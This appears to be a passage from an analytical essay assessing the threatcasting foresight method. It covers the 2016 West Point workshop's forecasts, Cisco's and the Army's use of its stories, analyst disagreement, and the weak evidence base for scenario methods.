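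They also expected attackers to use AI to watch the whole plain for openings. For example, a hostile state's AI might notice that a protester had taken down a system and use the opening to break in. The nearest match is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disrupted in 2025. The attackers used an AI agent to run the operation, and it carried out some stages autonomously. The campaign did not use an unusually large number of techniques, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score because of how the agent combined them. The standard catalogue of attack techniques has no entry for that kind of orchestration. The participants were right that AI would do much of an attacker's work, but people had chosen this campaign's targets beforehand, so it did not go as far as the scenario of an AI constantly watching for a stranger's mistake.

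A third statement, from one team's worksheet, was that attack and defence would keep their current balance. The team added "but is this a good assumption", and that doubt was more justified than the prediction. AI has made attacks easier to launch, but it also helps defenders find and repair flaws, and nobody has an agreed way to measure the balance. Counting attacks would not be enough, because attacks and successful defences can both increase. The statement also fits awkwardly with the rest of the work. In the summary of their conference talk, Johnson and Vanatta warn that blended attacks offer the greatest potential for "devastating offense" and make defence more complex, which suggests the balance would shift towards the attacker.

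Mike's story was wrong that self-driving trucks would be commonplace by 2025. The company Aurora started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston only that spring, with a tiny fleet, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. This error hardly affects the story, because trucks with human drivers would have carried the milk just as well. The refrigerators matter more, because the attack needs millions of them that can order groceries without anyone's approval, and few households had allowed that by 2025.

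### The milestones for 2020 and 2024

The milestones were targets for the Army and its partners, so a missed milestone does not mean that the workshop's forecast was wrong. When a milestone was met, other people had usually met it for their own reasons.

One target for 2020 was to "advocate, educate and enable" an encryption standard for connected devices. The US standards agency, NIST, had started work on encryption for small devices in 2013, before the workshop. It chose a method in 2023 and published the final standard in August 2025, five years late. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices in 2024, and the EU passed a wider law on the security of digital products the same year. British and European lawmakers did this without a bombing to prompt them. In Mike's story, the government regulates supply chains after the bombing but makes no real improvement to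 the security of appliances.

The participants wanted a public threat-sharing board where anyone could report a threat and see what others had reported. Their targets were modest. They planned a framework within four years and a set of requirements within eight, so even complete success would have produced only a document by 2024. Many industries already had centres where companies exchange warnings, and the FBI has taken reports of internet crime from the public since 2000, but no national board like the one the participants wanted had appeared by the end of 2025.

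The participants also wanted national cyber drills by 2020 and drills for very large cities by 2024. The Army Cyber Institute runs exercises for cities, called Jack Voltaic, with Houston in 2018 and Charleston and Savannah in 2020. But the first was in New York in August 2016, the same month as the workshop, so the workshop cannot have led to the series. The exercises are for officials and companies, whereas the participants had in mind something closer to a fire drill for everyone, perhaps with an app that took people through an imaginary emergency.

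The list of things to achieve included a government-approved digital identity by 2024. This is partly in place. Some US states issue digital driving licences, but there is no single national system. The list also included a unified stream of data shared by all government agencies. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share far more of their data with one another, and critics objected that this would make it easier to track and profile people. Several groups at the workshop had the same worry, so it is odd that the list made shared data a goal.

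### Why there is no score

Excluding the vague flag and the half-fulfilled one, three of the remaining eight flags happened. This count doesn't show how good the workshop's foresight was, because nobody said how likely each flag was.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which takes the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. Suppose that the participants had given each of these eight flags a 40 per cent chance. Their score would be

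(3 × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4²) / 8 = 0.235,

which is slightly better than the person who always says 50 per cent. If they had thought each flag 90 per cent likely, the same events would give them 0.51, which is terrible. The worksheets had no space for a probability, so either score, or almost any other, is possible. The choice of flags matters too. Swapping the NATO flag for "a benign product is hacked", which was bound to happen, would improve the tally without making anyone a better forecaster.

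Other scenario writers face the same difficulty. A World Economic Forum article (2025) looks back at a different set of cybersecurity scenarios. Its writers credit themselves with expecting AI and quantum computing to advance in sudden jumps, but accept that scenarios cannot predict the future precisely. They did not state a probability or define a jump, so it is hard to see how they could have been wrong.

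Threatcasting is also hard to evaluate because it aims to stop its own stories from coming true. Nobody used refrigerators to smuggle a dirty bomb into New York in 2025. Perhaps someone read the report and fixed a weakness, or port security was already good enough, or no terrorist group would ever have tried anything so complicated. The last explanation is by far the most likely, but the absence of a bomb fits all three. Johnson and Vanatta do not claim to have predicted the attack, and they write that "no single future is correct". To credit the workshop with prevention, someone would have to show that a particular port, company or Army unit changed what it did because of the story, and that the change would have hindered an attacker.

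## Is there evidence that threatcasting works?

Saying that threatcasting works could mean that it changes what institutions do, that it finds threats other people miss, or that its findings don't depend on who analyses the stories. There is some evidence that it has influenced decisions and almost none that it finds overlooked threats. The little evidence on analysts suggests that different people reach different findings.

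### What institutions did with it

The best-documented user is Cisco, the networking equipment maker. According to Brown, the refrigerator attack imagined at the first West Point workshop intrigued executives at Cisco's innovation lab, CHILL, and they asked Johnson to develop it. He turned it into a comic, *Two Days After Tuesday*. In the comic, a hostile state sponsors the terrorists, and their bomb reaches downtown New York instead of going off early near the port.

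In 2017 Cisco used the comic to introduce a two-day event on supply chains for companies including Citi, GE, Intel and the logistics firm DB Schenker. The event produced five ideas for new products or businesses. In an article that year, Johnson and Vanatta wrote that the companies attending funded four of the five on the spot, but their 2020 handbook chapter implies that they funded all five. The earlier figure is probably right, since it is more specific and was given within months of the event.

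Companies spent money after reading a threat future, but it is hard to tell how much the story influenced them. The event was called "Securing the Digitized Supply Chain Powered by Blockchain", so Cisco had chosen the technology before anyone discussed the threat. CHILL also existed to get companies to back joint projects within 48 hours.

Kate O'Keeffe, who ran CHILL, thought the story helped because people "aren't wired to imagine the future". She also said that her last three labs had invested in six outcomes, of which two still existed. If the supply-chain event was one of those labs and accounted for four or five of the six outcomes, it attracted far more money than the other two labs, which would be the best evidence that a threatcasting story made a difference. But O'Keeffe may have been counting only Cisco's own investments, and Vanatta and Johnson don't say which two outcomes survived.

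Their other industrial example is weaker. APICS, a trade association for supply-chain managers, offered threatcasting to its members and ran a workshop at its 2019 conference. The workshop concentrated on backcasting, which should have produced actions. But the results Vanatta and Johnson report are "urbanization, Africa, the young and elderly" and several similar headings. A manager could agree that Africa is important and still not know what action to take.

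The Army mainly used threatcasting to teach. The Army Cyber Institute brought together officers and soldiers from different branches for two days to turn threats from the first two reports into military stories, which became graphic novellas and animated films. In one novella, *11.25.27*, a soldier working on Thanksgiving tweets a complaint about a late shipment. The tweet sets off an attack that a local terror cell has prepared by breaking into the Army's automated supply chain, and two drones head for a specially loaded railcar at the Seattle docks. Colonel Hall, the Institute's director, said he hoped to influence industry, academia and the junior leaders who would have to deal with such problems. Vanatta and Johnson give no figures on how many soldiers read the novellas, what they remembered or whether they behaved differently afterwards.

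Brown explains that any planning based on these stories is secret. He takes the Threatcasting Lab's lasting relationships with the Institute, the FBI and the Secret Service as a sign that the method is valuable. Repeat business suggests that clients found the workshops worthwhile, but organisations also rehire consultants without following their advice. The clearest change inside the government is that the Institute used threatcasting to choose part of its own research. Apart from this and the Cisco funding, Johnson, Vanatta and Brown name no budget, doctrine or regulation in their published accounts that changed because of a workshop.

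Brown also describes a session that shows how hard such changes are. After a workshop on information warfare, the lab took two of the stories to the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where officers and academics spent a day working out responses. Several of their proposals for dealing with these new threats followed existing doctrine. One was that the military should be able to "insert an American narrative into any system, at any time". The lab's analysts objected that this assumed foreigners would find the narrative attractive, and that the armed forces lacked people with the languages and cultural knowledge to do it.

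### Four analysts and three stories

Brown, an Army lieutenant colonel, spent two years as Johnson's apprentice. He expected that following the same steps with the same workshop material would lead him to roughly the same conclusions as Johnson. It didn't, and this bothered him for quite some time.

Brown's dissertation is not an independent test of the method. Johnson sat on the committee, the Army Cyber Institute sponsored the degree, and Brown was due to work at the Institute afterwards. He also says that he assumes from the start that threatcasting works. But his admission about the conclusions is more believable because he had good reason to want them to match.

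To find out how other analysts worked, Brown gave four of them the same three stories, which he had adapted from an unpublished workshop on public health after the pandemic. Johnson had trained all four. They each recorded themselves thinking aloud while they summarised the stories, looked for themes and picked out anything new. Brown then interviewed each of them for about an hour.

The four used similar techniques but weighed the material differently. One counted sticky notes and treated an idea with only a few as a possible outlier. Another spent about an hour of a 66-minute session deciding what standard to judge the stories by. A third threw out first ideas because they would never be new. Brown noticed that all four paused when something struck them, often saying "interesting" or "huh", and that most could not say what had caused the reaction. None consciously considered whether their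 findings were responsible until he asked.

Brown describes how the four worked, but he doesn't set their findings side by side, so the study can't show how far they agreed. Researchers who sort texts into themes often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each label half of 44 stories as being about social collapse. By chance alone, they would agree on about 22. If they agree on 33, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Brown doesn't report kappa, but he recommends a shared spreadsheet where analysts can see one another's labels, and says this improves their agreement. It probably does, but partly because people will copy each other. The researchers on the Tempe report worked separately at first to avoid such copying.

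Brown eventually decided that the variation was "a feature of threatcasting and not a bug", because analysts with different backgrounds notice different things. That is a good reason to use several analysts, but it does little to defend the final report, because the client receives one set of findings and can't tell which of them another analyst would have missed.

Brown gives an example from 2020, when he, Johnson and a fellow student, Josh Massad, analysed 44 stories about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Brown was struck by small attacks whose effects spread from one part of society to another, such as a vaccine that wipes out Vietnam's fish and causes a food shortage. He called this "tipping the chain of attack", while Johnson preferred "destabilization". Brown's phrase got into the report, and Johnson's became part of its title. The team kept its final list of themes short,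 and Brown says that ideas seen only once or twice often get dropped. If the differences between analysts are so valuable, the lab should publish each analyst's separate findings alongside the agreed ones, so that clients can distinguish a threat all three found from one analyst's hunch.

### Finding what others miss

Brown thinks the highest aim of the analysis is to find something that permanently changes how people see a threat. But analysts judge novelty against what they already know. One of the four told him that perhaps 50 out of a hundred ideas would seem new to them, but that somebody else would already have come across almost all of those 50.

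One of Brown's main examples has this problem. A 2020 report from the lab concluded that a country can be at war and at peace at the same time. Brown presents this as an irreversible change in how we understand conflict, but the American diplomat George Kennan complained in 1948 that his country was too attached to a sharp distinction between peace and war. The idea may still have been useful to the lab's clients, but it was already available in published work.

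Workshop groups are also drawn to whatever is in the news. The stories about weapons of mass destruction came from a workshop in February 2020, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread globally. In the first round, 11 of the 15 stories were about engineered viruses or similar biological threats. The expert talks had covered bioterrorism, which explains part of this, but the dice did not stop people from writing about what was already on their minds. The moderators asked for other weapons in the second round and for more emphasis on cyberattacks in the third. This was sensible because the client wanted a range of threats, but it means readers can't conclude anything from how often each kind of weapon appeared.

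Johnson and Vanatta acknowledge some limits of threatcasting in their 2017 article. They say that they choose subjects in advance and so can't anticipate everything. For example, they leave out the discovery of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because it seems so unlikely. They also say that a workshop can't find a threat that nobody in the room can imagine, and they doubt that a threatcasting session in 1935 would have foreseen Hiroshima. In their technical note a year later, they still called it doubtful that anyone could have imagined the bomb from what was known in 1935, but added that threatcasting "could have gotten us closer to a Hiroshima prediction than most".

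History supports some of that confidence. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells, and in 1934 he applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction. A 1935 workshop that included Szilard might have done very well at anticipating the atomic bomb. But the British War Office, which needed to act on the threat, did not take it seriously. In October 1935 it looked at Szilard's patent and saw no reason to keep it secret.

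The 2018 note also proposes checking the stories with the automatic search for flags and with simulations like the one Nolan Hedglin began for his thesis, *Measuring the threat of emerging technologies using agent-based modeling*. Hedglin planned to run his test case, *Two Days After Tuesday*, in Repast, a free simulation toolkit. A finished version could have shown whether a manual override would get the scanner parts through in time, but not how likely terrorists were to try the attack, because Hedglin would have had to supply that probability himself.

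Neither proposal seems to have got much further. In the 2020 chapter, Vanatta and Johnson concede that the method's results "cannot be mathematically validated" and say only that they expect more quantitative work.

### Vivid stories and false alarms

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which adding detail to a story makes it seem more likely even though it makes the story less likely. In one experiment, professional analysts at a forecasting conference estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the first group's estimate should have included every case in which an invasion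 led to the break.

Threatcasting groups add detail to their scenarios, and each extra step that has to go right makes a scenario less likely. The milk plot needs at least five steps to go right, from hijacking the refrigerators to setting off the bomb. If each step has a generous 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, an attempt at the plot has at most about a 3 per cent chance of success.

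Johnson and Vanatta would reply that they are not predicting anything. For some actions, that is a complete answer. A bank that gives staff a safe way to report blackmail doesn't need Harriet's story to be likely, because the same scheme would help against many other blackmailers. But a rule about refrigerators that order milk is worth having only if something close to the milk story is likely enough.

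The reply is also hard to reconcile with how they recommend the method. They write that "vivid, visceral detail" makes spending on prevention feel more pressing to managers. A story that makes a threat feel more pressing without adding evidence may do so by making the threat feel more likely. Managers often neglect distant dangers, so a story might bring their concern closer to the right level, but it could also raise it well above that level. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan, the experts raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent.

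Brown is inconsistent about prediction too. He opposes methods that claim to predict the future and associates prediction with ego. Yet when a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021, while his team was writing up a workshop on extremism, he concluded that the event had "validated" two of their three main findings. To be consistent, he should also count events that don't fit the stories as evidence against the method.

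Readers may mistake a story for a forecast even when its writers don't. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises AI companies for rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack and using the scenario to press Congress to act. He argues that news media treat the scenario as evidence that such an attack is coming, because serious people are preparing for it. He traces this habit to the 1990s, citing a 1996 RAND study that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks. In the 2026 war with Iran, he writes, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

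Lawson is writing about company exercises and cyber war games, not threatcasting, and he agrees that planning for disasters is worthwhile. But his point applies to at least one account of the West Point report. Datamation's *Threatcasting Corporate Strategy Dealing with Excessive Tactical Thinking* describes the report as being about "an anticipated attack on Manhattan" and says the Army was preparing for "the next likely domestic attack", though Johnson and Vanatta had made neither claim.

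Participants at the 2016 workshop heard a better defence of taking unlikely threats seriously. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that stays silent during a fire can kill. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms in order to avoid one miss. In symbols, an action is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the threat, L is the loss that the action would prevent and C is what the action costs. If a reporting scheme at Harriet's bank costs $200,000 and would prevent a loss of $500 million, it is worth having as long as the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2,500.

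This reasoning works well for cheap precautions that protect against many threats at once, but less well for all the stories from a workshop. The owner of a smoke detector knows roughly what the house is worth, but a threatcasting group makes up how much damage its disaster would do. If the group decides that millions will die, as in *11.25.27*, almost any precaution seems justified. The costs also add up, since a single workshop can produce 44 stories, and people who hear too many warnings start to ignore them. Brown himself says that planning for every threat would be paralysing.

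A group can write a threat future without anything having happened in the world, so the story alone is a weak warning. The flags, which are events that would suggest the threat is developing, come closest to evidence of a real threat, but they are the part of the method that groups do worst.

### Evidence on scenario methods

There don't appear to be any independent evaluations of threatcasting, and evidence is also limited for foresight, the field it belongs to. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, calls foresight a relatively young discipline that relies heavily on practitioners. The think tank fp21, in *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, reports robust evidence that human forecasting and statistical prediction are useful, but little evidence for foresight methods. It calls this "a yellow light, not a red one", because people in the field have shown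 so little interest in testing their work. Forecasts are easier to test because anyone can score a probability once the event has or hasn't happened.

The European Environment Agency found several studies suggesting that scenario planning can help organisations develop robust strategies. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that a full scenario exercise made people less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated the foresight of 83 companies in 2008. Seven years later, the companies whose foresight best matched their needs were about a third more profitable than average. But well-run companies may be better at both foresight and making money, and none of these studies tested stories about a named victim ten years in the future.

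The Agency also found that scenarios have less effect when they identify threats that have no viable response. In principle this favours threatcasting, because each group has to propose actions before it finishes. But Brown calls backcasting a weakness of the method and says participants sometimes leave the backcasting parts of the form blank. He recommends a separate backcasting session with the people who would carry out the actions.

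*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) argues for testing scenario planning by experiment, and threatcasting would be fairly easy to test the same way. Half the groups at a workshop could use threatcasting's dice and stories, while the other half spent the same time listing threats and responses however they liked. Practitioners who didn't know which group had written what could then rate the results for novelty, plausibility and usefulness. Researchers would also have to ask the participants a year later what they had done about the threats they identified.
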